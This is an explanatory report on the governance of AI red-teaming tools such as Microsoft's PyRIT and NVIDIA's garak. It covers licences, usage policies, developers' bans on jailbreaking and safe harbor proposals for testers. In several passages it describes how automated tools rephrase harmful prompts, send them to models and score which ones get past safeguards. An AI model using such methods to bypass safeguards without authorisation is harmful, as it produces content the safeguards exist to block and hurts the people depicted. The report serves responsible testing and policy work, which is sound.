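# Responsible use of AI red-teaming tools: consent, privacy and accountability for what they generate

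## What is an AI red-teaming tool, and whom can its use harm?

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it, to find its failures before somebody else exploits them. In AI, the system is usually a chatbot, an image generator or a product built on one, and the attack is usually text or an image meant to make the system misbehave. An AI red-teaming tool is software that automates these attacks by sending large numbers of inputs to a model and scoring the responses. Because the tool works by getting a model to produce the material its safeguards exist to prevent, using it raises questions about permission, consent and safekeeping that most software testing doesn't.

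### From the military to chatbots

Red-teaming is older than its name. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute Data & Society and the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), traces the practice back to the devil's advocates of the Catholic Church and to military wargames. The US military had "red teams" as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). They modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, while a blue team represented the United States.

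Computer security adopted the idea as hackers became professionals. In the 1980s, governments and newspapers mostly portrayed people who broke into computers as criminals. In 1998, the US Senate invited L0pht, a hacker collective, to testify on how to improve security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report flaws. Much of the current argument over who may test an AI model repeats one that people in computer security had in those decades.

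Security professionals also distinguish red teaming from penetration testing. A penetration tester looks for exploitable weaknesses in a given system, whereas a red team examines the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures. By that standard, a lot of AI "red teaming" isn't red teaming, which annoyed some of the security practitioners whom Singh and colleagues interviewed. One said that much of it was scanning for ordinary problems that developers should have caught before release.

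Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. At first, the team looked for conventional security holes and ways to fool older machine-learning models. Red teaming of generative models developed in 2022, when Google DeepMind used one language model to write test prompts for another, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its models, then published a dataset of 38,961 attacks. In August 2023, the DEF CON security conference hosted a public contest to attack models from eight developers. That October, a US executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

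That definition leaves open what a red team should test, how it should work and what counts as success. Feffer and colleagues compared six published exercises, surveyed the research literature, and found no agreement on these questions. A usage policy that permits "red teaming" therefore has to list the activities it covers.

"Jailbreak" is generally understood to mean an input written to make a model produce what its safeguards would normally block. Not every red-team prompt is a jailbreak. Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge that began in 2023, asked people for innocent-looking prompts that led image generators to produce unsafe pictures. Some ordinary wording produced unrequested nudity.

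### The parts of a tool

Microsoft's *PyRIT* (Python Risk Identification Tool) is an open-source toolkit for red teaming, built to handle a large volume of testing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 Microsoft's team had run over 80 operations covering more than 100 products, and that testing everything by hand had become impractical.

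A run starts with a set of prompts, typically requests that the target, the model or product under test, should refuse. Converters rephrase the prompts or change their format or medium, and an operator can stack several converters. Another component sends the result to the target. PyRIT connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others. It can also control a web browser, so an operator can test a finished application as well as a bare model.

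A scorer labels each reply. The label may be as simple as whether the target blocked the prompt. The scorer can be a language model or a set of rules that the operator writes. PyRIT's memory then stores the conversations, scores and results in a database. Microsoft's *PyRIT* documentation presents this database as something to export and share with a team. Microsoft uses the term "attack" for the component that connects these parts and runs them in order.

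Microsoft compares the components to Lego bricks, because an operator can swap any of them and use the prompts from one attack in another. This design is good engineering, but people can also share the prompt set and the stored results without the software, so rules that cover only the code won't apply to them.

Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* describes a version of PyRIT tied to the company's cloud platform. Its default scan creates ten prompts in each of four categories (violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, self-harm), 40 in all. Each attack strategy the operator adds sends the whole set again in altered form, so four strategies would bring the total to 200. The results file stores every prompt with its reply and includes an "attack success rate", the percentage of attacks that drew an undesirable response. A rate of 10% would leave the operator with 20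 new pieces of harmful text. The cloud version handles only text, but PyRIT itself also works with images, audio and video, where the stored items can be much worse.

### The parties

The tool maker writes and releases the software, often with its prompts. PyRIT's makers are Microsoft's AI red team and outside contributors, who need not be experienced red teamers. The operator runs the tool against a target. Inside Microsoft, the maker and the operator can be the same people, but anyone can operate a public tool, and its maker may never learn who the operators are.

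A test can also harm the target's developer, who may have commissioned it or may know nothing about it. Many products combine one company's model with another company's application, so a single test affects both companies.

The people whom an output depicts or names are in the weakest position because they usually don't know a test is happening. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes threat models, which set out who might attack a system, how, and with what consequences. One of them includes mental and social harm to the people shown in images.

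Human reviewers read or view the outputs because automatic scorers make mistakes. Some reviewers are salaried experts, and others are low-paid crowdworkers who may spend their working day on offensive material. The public benefits if the developer fixes the flaws and suffers if the flaws spread first.

### Three routes to harm

Attacking a system without permission can cause harm even when the attacker means well. Singh and colleagues retell a case from outside AI in which KSDK, a television station in St. Louis, tested the entry security of local schools on its own initiative and without adequate safety protocols. The test caused a lockdown and a panic. In an AI operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, Microsoft's in-house testers got private user data out of an application as part of their job. If a stranger had done the same, it would have been a data breach, however good the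 stranger's intentions.

A red-teaming test can itself produce harmful content, and permission to test the system does not prevent this. Someone who runs an openly released image model on a home computer intrudes on nobody's system, but can still create a sexual picture of a real person or an image that is illegal to make. Microsoft's list of safety harms to test for includes child abuse content. The Adversarial Nibbler results suggest that an operator may also produce such material by accident, so a rule against *requesting* it would not be enough.

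If prompts or outputs leak, others can reuse a prompt that worked to attack any model with the same weakness, and each copy of an image of a real person can hurt that person again. But keeping attacks secret also prevents other testers from learning from them. Feffer and colleagues found no standard practice for what to publish. Of the six exercises they studied, three published examples of harmful behaviour, one of those three released a full dataset, and work on national security kept its specifics private.

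A careful operator can avoid one of these harms and still cause another. A company might authorise a test of its own product, which settles permission, but then leave the results in a folder that everyone in the firm can open.

### Dual use, and why nobody can recall a published tool

A dual-use technology can be used both to protect and to harm. Policy documents mostly apply the term to AI models that could help someone do harm, such as building a weapon. The term fits red-teaming tools at least as well, since PyRIT sends the same prompts whether the operator wants to fix the target or abuse it.

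A published tool may not help an attacker much with a single attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that basic techniques often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and note that handwritten jailbreaks already circulate widely on online forums. A tool adds volume, automatic scoring and a record of what worked. These save labour for attackers as well as testers, though the Microsoft team does not measure how much. In support of automation, the team says PyRIT let it find serious flaws faster and cover more kinds of risk. That is a real benefit, but the claim comes from the tool's own maker.

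If publishing a tool turns out to be a mistake, the maker can't undo it. An AI governance expert in the Data & Society study made this point about model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, because after release someone has a copy and can pass it on. The same is true of software such as PyRIT. Version 1.2.1 is a download of less than 20 megabytes from a public package index, and if Microsoft deleted it, every existing copy would still run. Microsoft can close a user's account for the cloud version, which requires an account and a project with Microsoft in one of five supported regions. A tool maker has most of its influence before release, or for as long as it keeps part of the tool on its own servers.

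### The kinds of rule that can bind a user

Several sorts of rule can apply to one test, and people often run them together.

| Kind of rule | Who sets it | Whom it binds | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The copyright holder, usually the tool maker | Anyone who copies, changes or passes on the software or data | The right to use it; a copyright claim |
| Terms of service | The company that runs the target or hosts the tool | Its customers and account holders | The account; a lawsuit |
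| Usage policy | Whoever provides the tool, dataset or model | Users, if a licence or contract makes the policy binding | Access, or nothing at all if no contract backs it |
| Professional code | An employer or professional body | Its staff or members | A job, membership, reputation |
| Law | Legislatures and courts | Everyone in the jurisdiction | Damages, fines, prison |

The usage policy describes how people should behave but, unlike the other entries in the table, it may be no more than a request on its own. Law is the only entry that applies to people who never agreed to anything, and it is hard to determine who is legally liable for a tool's output.

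The rules can also conflict, as when a tool's licence allows every use but the target's terms forbid adversarial testing. Singh and colleagues report that US law did not protect researchers who tested models in good faith, and that those who broke a company's terms risked suspension or a lawsuit. Contracted testers are also bound by non-disclosure agreements.

### How people do it in practice

The Data & Society study is useful because its researchers asked practitioners what they actually do. The researchers conducted 26 interviews between August 2023 and May 2024 and observed three public events: the DEF CON contest, an expert test of election information, and a community event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. The sample isn't representative, and the researchers don't claim it is. They recruited through their own networks and then through earlier interviewees, and ARVA had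 helped host the DEF CON event. The fieldwork is also more than two years old, which matters most for the interviewees' comments on automation.

They found that an organiser typically gathers a group, gives it access to a system, invites it to provoke bad behaviour, and analyses the results. Most practitioners wanted this to happen shortly before release, after other checks. Several distrusted full automation because they thought a person eventually has to decide what a result means. One compared red teaming to a rapid COVID-19 test, where a positive result probably means there is a problem but a negative one proves very little.

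Most of the weaknesses were in the arrangements around the testing. Crowdworkers on piece rates took shortcuts, such as filling in one insulting template over and over. Some contracted testers chose not to report a safety issue to the company that had hired them, because they feared that their non-disclosure agreement would then stop them from discussing it publicly. Companies rarely told outside testers what they had done with the findings. This matters when deciding whether to allow the work at all, because if nobody acts on the results, the test has created harmful material for no benefit.

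For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. They concluded that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is. An automated tool that takes its prompts from a dataset with these gaps will repeat them at scale.

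Testers can be at risk too. A community college student who took part in the event at DEF CON told Singh and colleagues that she saw the value of opening up evaluation to more people. But she worried that participants might give away personal information without knowing or agreeing to it, and that the companies might want that information more than the feedback.

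## What does "research only" mean in the terms of existing tools?

People who release red-teaming tools usually describe them as being for research or defence, but few make this a condition of use. PyRIT, NVIDIA's garak and the HarmBench test set are all open source, and standard open-source licences let people use software for any purpose. Organisations that provide a model or service have firmer rules and can cut users off, but they disagree about whether to exempt researchers.

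### What the makers ask of users

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft released PyRIT in the hope that others would use it to find flaws in "their own GenAI systems", but users have no duty to share that aim. Ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source projects, lists PyRIT under the MIT licence, which is very permissive. On the tool's download page, Microsoft doesn't limit its purpose or targets, but it does forbid people who modify PyRIT from using Microsoft's trademarks in a way that implies Microsoft sponsors the result.

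NVIDIA's garak is a scanner with more than 190 "probes", sets of prompts that each look for a particular weakness. Its download page, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, compares it to nmap and Metasploit, two long-established tools for testing networks. NVIDIA releases it under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. The first worked example on the page scans a commercial OpenAI model and doesn't mention permission. A different page, *Red teaming in the wild*, tells users to "be cautious" with models they don't own or lack permission to test. This is sensible advice, but ignoring it doesn't breach the licence.

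Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, released 510 descriptions of harmful behaviour, along with software for comparing attacks and defences. Their main rule for users concerns fair scoring and forbids tuning an attack or defence on the 410 behaviours reserved for the final test. To limit misuse, they cut details that could help a wrongdoer and released copyrighted passages only as cryptographic hashes, a kind of fingerprint that can't be turned back into the text. They say the trimming makes the removed information useless to malicious actors. That may be true of the dataset, but the code is openly available too, and an operator can use it with other prompts.

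*Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool, which turns published jailbreak research into reusable tests, and has stronger wording about targets. It supports "authorized red teaming" and says that nobody should use the framework or its outputs for unauthorised testing. It also acknowledges that the tool could lower the barrier to misuse, and recommends deciding what to release, and to whom, according to risk. These statements are in the declarations at the back of the paper, where someone who only wants the software may never see them.

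Two organisations have full usage policies. The *Responsible use guidelines* (2024) of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit whose releases include a large dataset of jailbreak prompts, cover its models, datasets and applications. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) of Gray Swan, an AI security company, covers everyone who uses its products. The table compares these policies with the terms of the four tools. For HarmBench and Paper2Skill, it uses the papers' statements on ethics and release.

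| Tool or policy | Licence | Limit on purpose | Authorised target required | Rule on real people | Contact for misuse | Penalty for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's PyRIT | MIT | None | No | None | None; the security contact is for flaws in PyRIT | None |
| NVIDIA's garak | Apache 2.0 | None | No; "be cautious" without permission | None | General address only | None |
| HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues | Open source | None | No | None | None | None |
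| Paper2Skill, by Wu and colleagues | None named in the declarations | Asks for evaluation and defence only | Asks users to avoid "unauthorized testing" | None | None | None |
| Ai2's guidelines | Depends on the tool; website terms also apply | Long list of banned uses, with "Research Use" exempt | No | Bans harassment, doxing and false identities, except in research | Yes | Loss of access |
| Gray Swan's policy | None named; the policy covers products and services | Long list of banned uses, with no research exemption | Partly; bans help with "unauthorized access" to systems | Bans "deceptive fake likenesses" and impersonation | None in the policy | Suspension or loss of access |

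Only Ai2 and Gray Swan state a penalty, which for both is loss of access. That penalty can be enforced for a hosted service but not for downloaded software. Ai2 also says that changes to its guidelines won't apply to tools people have already accessed.

### Two ways to treat research

Ai2 bans phishing, malicious code and attacks that extract personal information from a model. A red team might need to test for all of these, so Ai2 exempts use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption applies to the whole list of banned uses, which also includes doxing and the sexualisation of minors. The law still applies to researchers, but the guidelines don't state which of these uses are allowed or what precautions they require. Ai2 also reserves the right to end access "at our sole discretion" for harms that aren't on the list, and researchers can't easily tell whether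 the exemption protects them from that.

Gray Swan's policy has no research exemption. It bans using the company's products to provide instructions for harmful substances, generate phishing attempts or create chatbot personas with hateful views. Taken literally, it prohibits much of what a red team does, even though Gray Swan works in AI security. The company seems unlikely to suspend a customer for running the tests it sold them, and under the policy a breach only "may" lead to suspension. But the customer still has to rely on the company's discretion or on a separate contract.

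Both problems arise because red-teaming tools like HarmBench make the requests that ordinary usage policies forbid. To write HarmBench's behaviours, Mazeika and colleagues summarised the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide to what a model should refuse. If the maker of such a tool copies a chatbot's usage policy, the policy will ban the tool's normal operation. The maker then has to write an exemption, and its wording matters more than the rest of the policy.

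### Four meanings of "research only"

"Research only" can limit why somebody uses a tool, who may use it, where they may run it, or whether they may use it commercially. These limits give very different results in cases such as a company running garak on its own customer-service chatbot before launch, or a hobbyist, with no university or employer involved, running the same scan on another company's public chatbot out of curiosity.

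Ai2 limits the purpose of use. The company might meet that limit, since checking a product before release is a normal part of "research and development". But Ai2's exemption uses the words "scientific" and "sole purpose", and the company also wants to sell the product. The word "scientific" is a particular problem for garak, since a routine scan can be useful without being science. Garak's *FAQ* answers "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity, because the scores have no common scale and can't be compared across probes.

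The hobbyist might also meet the terms, because curiosity is a respectable motive for research and Ai2 does not require a university post, a written plan or the target's consent. An outsider would struggle to check the motive. According to garak's makers, each run produces a file of every prompt and response. An auditor can use it to see what the operator sent, but not whether the operator was doing research or just wanted the answers.

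If the rule is about who may use the tool, somebody can at least check it against a university address or a company registration, which isn't possible with a user's state of mind. Who gets access then depends on which groups the rule lists. "Academic researchers only" excludes the company, even though it has the best reason to run the test, while "researchers and developers of affected products" lets it in. Both rules exclude the hobbyist, however careful they are. Ai2 hints at this approach when it says that researchers may get broader access to some tools than the general public.

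A limit on place would confine the tool to an isolated environment, such as a copy of the model on a server with no outside users. None of the six policies and tools in the table has this rule. The company could comply, but flaws often come from the way a finished product combines the model with filters, databases and other software, and a test of an isolated copy can miss them. The hobbyist can't comply, because they have no copy of the public chatbot to isolate. A limit on place also wouldn't stop someone from making sexual pictures on a home computer, so it would protect the owners of live systems much better than the people an output might depict.

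Finally, the phrase can mean non-commercial. Datasets often carry this limit, for example through Creative Commons "NonCommercial" licences, which exclude uses aimed primarily at commercial advantage or payment. The company testing its own product could easily breach such a limit, and its lawyers would probably advise it not to take the risk. The hobbyist, who earns nothing, would comply. This is backwards as a safety measure, because it excludes the company, which has permission to test, but not the hobbyist, who doesn't.

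None of these limits requires the target's owner to agree to the test. Wu and colleagues come closest, because "unauthorized testing" refers to permission rather than the tester's motive or job. By that standard, the company's test is authorized, but the hobbyist's is not unless the chatbot's developer has invited outside testing. Many developers forbid such testing without prior approval.

### Why an open-source licence can't carry the limit

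A tool maker can't impose a "research only" rule through a standard open-source licence, because "open source" means, in part, that anyone may use the software for any purpose.

The usual standard for open source licences is the Open Source Definition, ten criteria maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that approves licences. The fifth criterion forbids discrimination against persons or groups. The sixth forbids licences from restricting use of the program in a specific field of endeavour, with bans on business use and genetic research as examples. Together, they rule out licences that limit the software to certain purposes, certain kinds of user or non-commercial use. A licence that confined the software to an isolated environment would very probably fail too.

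*License* (Astley, 2025) applies the standard MIT licence to a public repository on prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model will read). The licence lets anyone who obtains a copy "deal in the Software without restriction", which includes modifying, publishing and selling it. If a maker adds "for research purposes only" to the documentation of a tool under this licence, the documentation conflicts with the licence. A user could reasonably rely on the licence and treat that phrase as a request. They could also publish their own copy of the tool without it, so long as they kept the copyright notice.

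This rule exists because modern software combines parts from many authors. If every part had its own list of approved purposes, a user would have to obey all the lists at once, even if some contradicted each other. Open-source developers decided this would make shared software unworkable, and accepted that some people would use their work for things they disliked.

An open-source licence lets people copy and run a tool such as Microsoft's PyRIT, but it can't give them permission to attack somebody else's chatbot.

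A maker can choose a more restrictive licence and stop calling the tool open source. Microsoft could do this with a future version of PyRIT, but existing copies would keep the MIT licence, so the change would mostly affect new features.

### How responsible-AI licences try to do it

Some AI developers have given up the open-source label. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) give users broad rights to copy and modify a work but forbid certain uses. They became widely known in 2022, when the BigScience research project used one for its language model BLOOM and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted a closely related licence. Versions exist for models, data, applications and source code, so the maker of a red-teaming tool could in principle use one.

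The restrictions are terms of the licence, so a user who breaks them goes beyond what the copyright holder has permitted, and the holder may have a legal claim. The licence also requires anyone who passes on the work, or a modified version of it, to impose the same restrictions on whoever receives it. The conditions are therefore supposed to apply to every copy, including those the original developer doesn't know about, which a request in a paper's declarations can't achieve.

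To enforce the terms, the developer still has to find out about the breach, identify the person responsible and decide that a lawsuit is worth the money. The discussion of enforcement covers whether developers ever do this. A copyright claim also requires a copyright, which is doubtful for a list of short prompts and disputed for a model's weights. Copyright in source code is better established, so the approach suits tools better than models in this respect.

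The list of forbidden uses is harder to adapt. RAIL restrictions were written for models, and they cover uses such as harassing people or spreading falsehoods to hurt them. If a red-teaming tool came with a flat ban on *generating* harassment, its users would break the licence by running it. Some existing clauses avoid this by referring to intent. The Stable Diffusion licence, for example, forbids generating false information for the purpose of harming others, and an honest tester has no such purpose. But proving what an operator intended is then a problem again. A clause about conduct, such as a ban on testing systems without their owner's permission, would be much easier to apply.

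### Do such clauses do any good?

Critics of use restrictions argue that vague clauses deter the wrong people. A careful company reads the licence, asks its lawyers, gets an uncertain answer and picks another tool, while someone who wants to make abusive images doesn't read the licence at all. On this view, the restriction leaves a less responsible group of users on average, because it only removes people who care about rules.

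A similar restriction has already caused problems in open-source software. In the early 2000s, the programmer Douglas Crockford added a sentence to the MIT licence requiring people to use his software for good, not evil. By his own account, he later had to give IBM special permission because its lawyers couldn't promise that none of its customers would do anything evil. In 2009, Google's code-hosting service refused to host a project with this clause, and in 2016 the Apache Software Foundation barred its projects from including software under the licence. The clause created compliance problems for honest users, and it is hard to imagine it stopping anyone who intended harm.

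The clauses in AI policies are more specific than "evil", but some are still very loose. Ai2 forbids belittling victims of serious harm and perpetuating racism or sexism, in both cases "even if unintentional". Gray Swan forbids using manipulated media to portray someone in an "unflattering light", which, read strictly, covers most political cartoons. Both organisations say their lists aren't exhaustive, so even a cautious user who complies with every item can't be sure of complying with the policy.

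Defenders reply that other people can act on a clause even if the wrongdoer ignores it. A software host can cite the tool's terms when it removes an abusive copy. An employer can discipline an employee who ran the tool outside its permitted scope, and a conference can ask researchers who submit a paper whether they complied. Without a written rule, each of them would have to invent a standard after the event and defend it against someone who says they were never told. Honest testers can also use the clause to show an employer or a target that they kept to published terms.

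The reply is right only for some clauses. It requires a third party with some hold over the user, such as control of an account or a job, and a lone hobbyist with a downloaded copy may not answer to anyone like that. It also requires a rule that the third party can apply without judging the user's intent. A hosting company can ask an operator for written permission from the target's owner, but asking whether the work is "research" achieves little, since the operator will say yes. The critics therefore have a good case against loose wording, but a much weaker one against a short rule about permission.

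### Limiting access instead of use

A maker can also restrict who gets the tool rather than what it is used for. *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson, 2022) describes software that attacks image search engines designed to show a fair mix of people. Earlier researchers in the area had published their attack code, but Ghosh and colleagues decided to share theirs only with researchers at research universities, as identified by lists such as the Carnegie Classification of US colleges, and at companies that make potentially vulnerable products.

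They explain that they chose to "restrict who may access our source code rather than the uses" because the same attack has a legitimate use in auditing, where an outsider tests a search engine without seeing its inner workings. A ban on attacking live systems might have stopped those audits. So a university researcher who receives the code can put it to any lawful use, whereas users of Ai2's tools can work for any employer but must stay within the permitted uses.

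The company from the earlier example would get this code if its own products were at risk. At the time, the authors knew of few services besides Shopify and LinkedIn that used fair ranking, so few companies would have qualified. The hobbyist would not get the code, and on a plain reading, neither would an investigative journalist, a civil-rights group or a student at a community college, which the Carnegie list does not count as a research university. This is uncomfortable because the authors found that the attack only ever favoured groups that already had an advantage, and the people with most reason to check a search engine for it may be outside the institutions on the list.

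The main strength of an access limit is that the maker decides who can have the software before they get it, so there is no need to find and pursue them afterwards. The limit doesn't depend on a copyright claim or on a stranger reading the licence. But somebody has to answer requests and check identities for as long as the code is worth having. Once a recipient has a copy, the protection depends on that recipient's security and honesty, and even a university laboratory can leak the file through carelessness.

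Restricting access to a tool's code also offers limited protection when the method is public. Ghosh and colleagues withheld their code, but their paper describes the attack, so a skilled reader could rebuild it. They claim only that their process avoids supplying bad actors with "ready-made attack tools", which is a modest and believable aim. Anyone can already download garak or PyRIT, so it is too late to achieve even that for them, but their makers could still restrict new prompt sets. Holders of sensitive datasets use similar controls, often with signed terms. Such terms can also limit use, so a maker can restrict both access and use.

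## When does a tester have permission to attack a system?

A tester has permission when whoever controls the target has agreed to the test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from attacking a model's safeguards without approval, and US law gives patchy protection to people who do it anyway.

### What the developers' terms allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", in the same list as harassment and weapons development. OpenAI doesn't define either phrase. The policies also allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", so a researcher can presumably measure how often a model gets medical questions wrong, but measuring how easily a user can talk the model into giving dangerous medical advice might count as unsolicited safety testing.

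OpenAI decides case by case whether to make exceptions for "specific partners". It considers who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An approval covers only that partner and that use, and may come with written terms.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans bypassing the company's guardrails, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) ban jailbreaking and adversarial prompting "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs", so a tester gets permission by joining one of those programmes.

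If a tester ignores these terms, Google may suspend or delete their whole Google Account, which for many people includes their email, although they can appeal. OpenAI enforces its terms partly through an automatic check, introduced with GPT-5, that sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. A scan with a tool like garak could easily trigger this, because it sends a stream of requests that look like misuse. A company that scanned its own product might then lose access to the model the product runs on.

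Some customers reach these models through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models through one account. Its *Red Teaming* policy requires approval before any adversarial test, because most of those developers' terms don't support such testing. Applicants describe their research, the models they want to test, their planned techniques and their timeline. An answer generally takes five business days. Customers who test without approval risk a ban from one provider or from the whole platform. Paying for a setting that prevents prompt storage doesn't hide a test, since some safety filters read prompts in transit.

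These terms complicate the example of a company that runs garak on its own customer-service chatbot. The company controls the application, but OpenAI may own the model and OpenRouter may provide the connection to it, and each has its own rules. OpenAI seems unlikely to object to a business checking its own product before launch, but OpenAI's ban has no exception for this.

The tool may also use another language model to write attacks or score replies. Anthropic forbids customers from using its products to bypass other services' guardrails or terms. But it allows security testing of systems that the user owns or has the owner's authorisation to test, and it runs a Cyber Verification Program for people whose work its filters would otherwise block. An operator who uses Claude to attack another company's chatbot therefore needs to consider both Anthropic's terms and the target's.

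### Why developers want testers to ask first

A monitoring system can't easily distinguish a researcher's jailbreak from a criminal's, because the text may be identical. If testers apply in advance, the developer knows which accounts to expect jailbreak attempts from. OpenRouter says it requires approval so that it can coordinate with the model providers and keep them from flagging the customer's account.

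Approval also lets a developer set conditions, such as how the tester will contain harmful output and when they may publish. Anthropic supports publication but asks researchers to coordinate the timing to avoid harming customers, according to disclosure terms quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

A company that approves its testers can turn away its critics. OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers, for example, works on tests that OpenAI commissions, and CyberScoop reports that some members may take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers can find flaws, but they aren't independent in the way an auditor or a journalist is.

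The argument for requiring approval is strongest when a developer gives testers something that ordinary customers don't have, such as a model with its safety filters switched off. It is much weaker when someone types prompts into a public chatbot, where the filters are still on and any other customer could do the same.

### The safe harbor proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that developers protect honest testers without choosing them individually. A safe harbor is a promise not to penalise people who follow stated rules, and many companies already offered one to conventional security researchers.

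"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reviews the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Some had safe harbors, but these were mostly limited to traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. They didn't cover a tester who got a model to produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, so their safe harbors give testers little protection in a dispute. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and the paper found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

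They also knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. They describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had investigated what he called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or justification. Suspensions like these can cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open another account.

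This shows that suspensions happened, but not how often. The authors withhold the other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, give no count, and have an obvious interest in the outcome. They also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. But their informal sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so it could understate the effect of the terms.

Some of the researchers interviewed had an incentive to choose tamer tests, such as text instead of images, to avoid trouble. Much of the field also worked on Meta's Llama models, which people can download and attack on their own machines without risking the loss of an account. This is a sensible way to avoid the permission problem, but it means that outsiders learn most about the models that are easiest to test and less about some of the products people use.

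The proposal has two parts because a tester faces two different threats:

- **Legal safe harbor:** The developer promises not to sue over good-faith research. It treats the research as authorised under anti-hacking law and waives any conflicting terms of service for that purpose. If somebody else sues the tester, the developer will make it known that the research was in good faith.
- **Technical safe harbor:** The developer makes reasonable efforts not to suspend the accounts of good-faith researchers, offers a transparent appeal, and restores accounts that it closed by mistake.

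A company's promise not to sue does not stop an automatic filter from closing a researcher's account. Restoring the account also does not stop the company's lawyers from sending the researcher a letter.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems in scope, avoid disrupting them, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it at once and delete every copy. These duties depend on what testers do, not who employs them, so a careful hobbyist could qualify.

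Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals who abused a model would gain nothing by claiming to be researchers, because the protection applies only to people who can later show that they followed the rules. This condition works well for lawsuits, where a court has time to look at the evidence, but less well for account suspensions, because a developer has to decide quickly whether to stop what looks like an attack.

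The paper acknowledges that this is the hard part. It suggests that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by them. That would take the choice away from the developer but again favor people with an institution behind them. The paper also proposes an alternative, an independent appeal after a suspension, which would be fairer to hobbyists but leave them locked out while they waited.

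### What companies have adopted since

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by some of the same authors, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

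The most concrete step since then came in January 2026, when HackerOne, a company that runs programmes through which outsiders report flaws to its customers, announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party sues. The safe harbor covers research into how an AI system behaves, including unwanted outputs and ways round its safeguards. An older HackerOne safe harbor covers conventional security research, and an organisation can adopt either one alone.

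HackerOne fixes one of the faults in the policies that Longpre and colleagues reviewed by saying that a company shouldn't decide on its own whether a tester acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to established good practice. The company also can't withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne's commitments provide most of a legal safe harbor but little of a technical one, because they mainly cover legal claims and don't include a promise to keep accounts open.

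Each organisation must opt in to the AI safe harbor, whereas the older safe harbor is on by default for new programmes. Adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't change which systems are in scope, and it covers only systems the organisation owns or controls. An airline that adopted it for a chatbot built on OpenAI's model could promise not to sue, but it couldn't make that promise on OpenAI's behalf.

It is hard to tell which companies have adopted the AI safe harbor, because the launch announcement doesn't name any. It lists Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and others as HackerOne customers, but being a customer doesn't give testers permission to attack a company's systems. Adopters display a badge on their HackerOne page, so a tester should look for the badge and read the scope beside it.

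### What US law protects

Without a company's promise, a tester in the United States must rely on the general law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal anti-hacking statute, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. It allows prosecutions and private lawsuits.

It is unclear how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to jailbreaking, since the tester usually has a valid account and only sends text. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to information on a computer don't violate the Act merely by obtaining it for an improper reason. This helps testers, but the Court left open whether a company's written terms can define what someone is entitled to access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have terms against jailbreaking.

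In 2022, the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harming anyone, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. It only guides federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue, and a later administration could change it without Congress.

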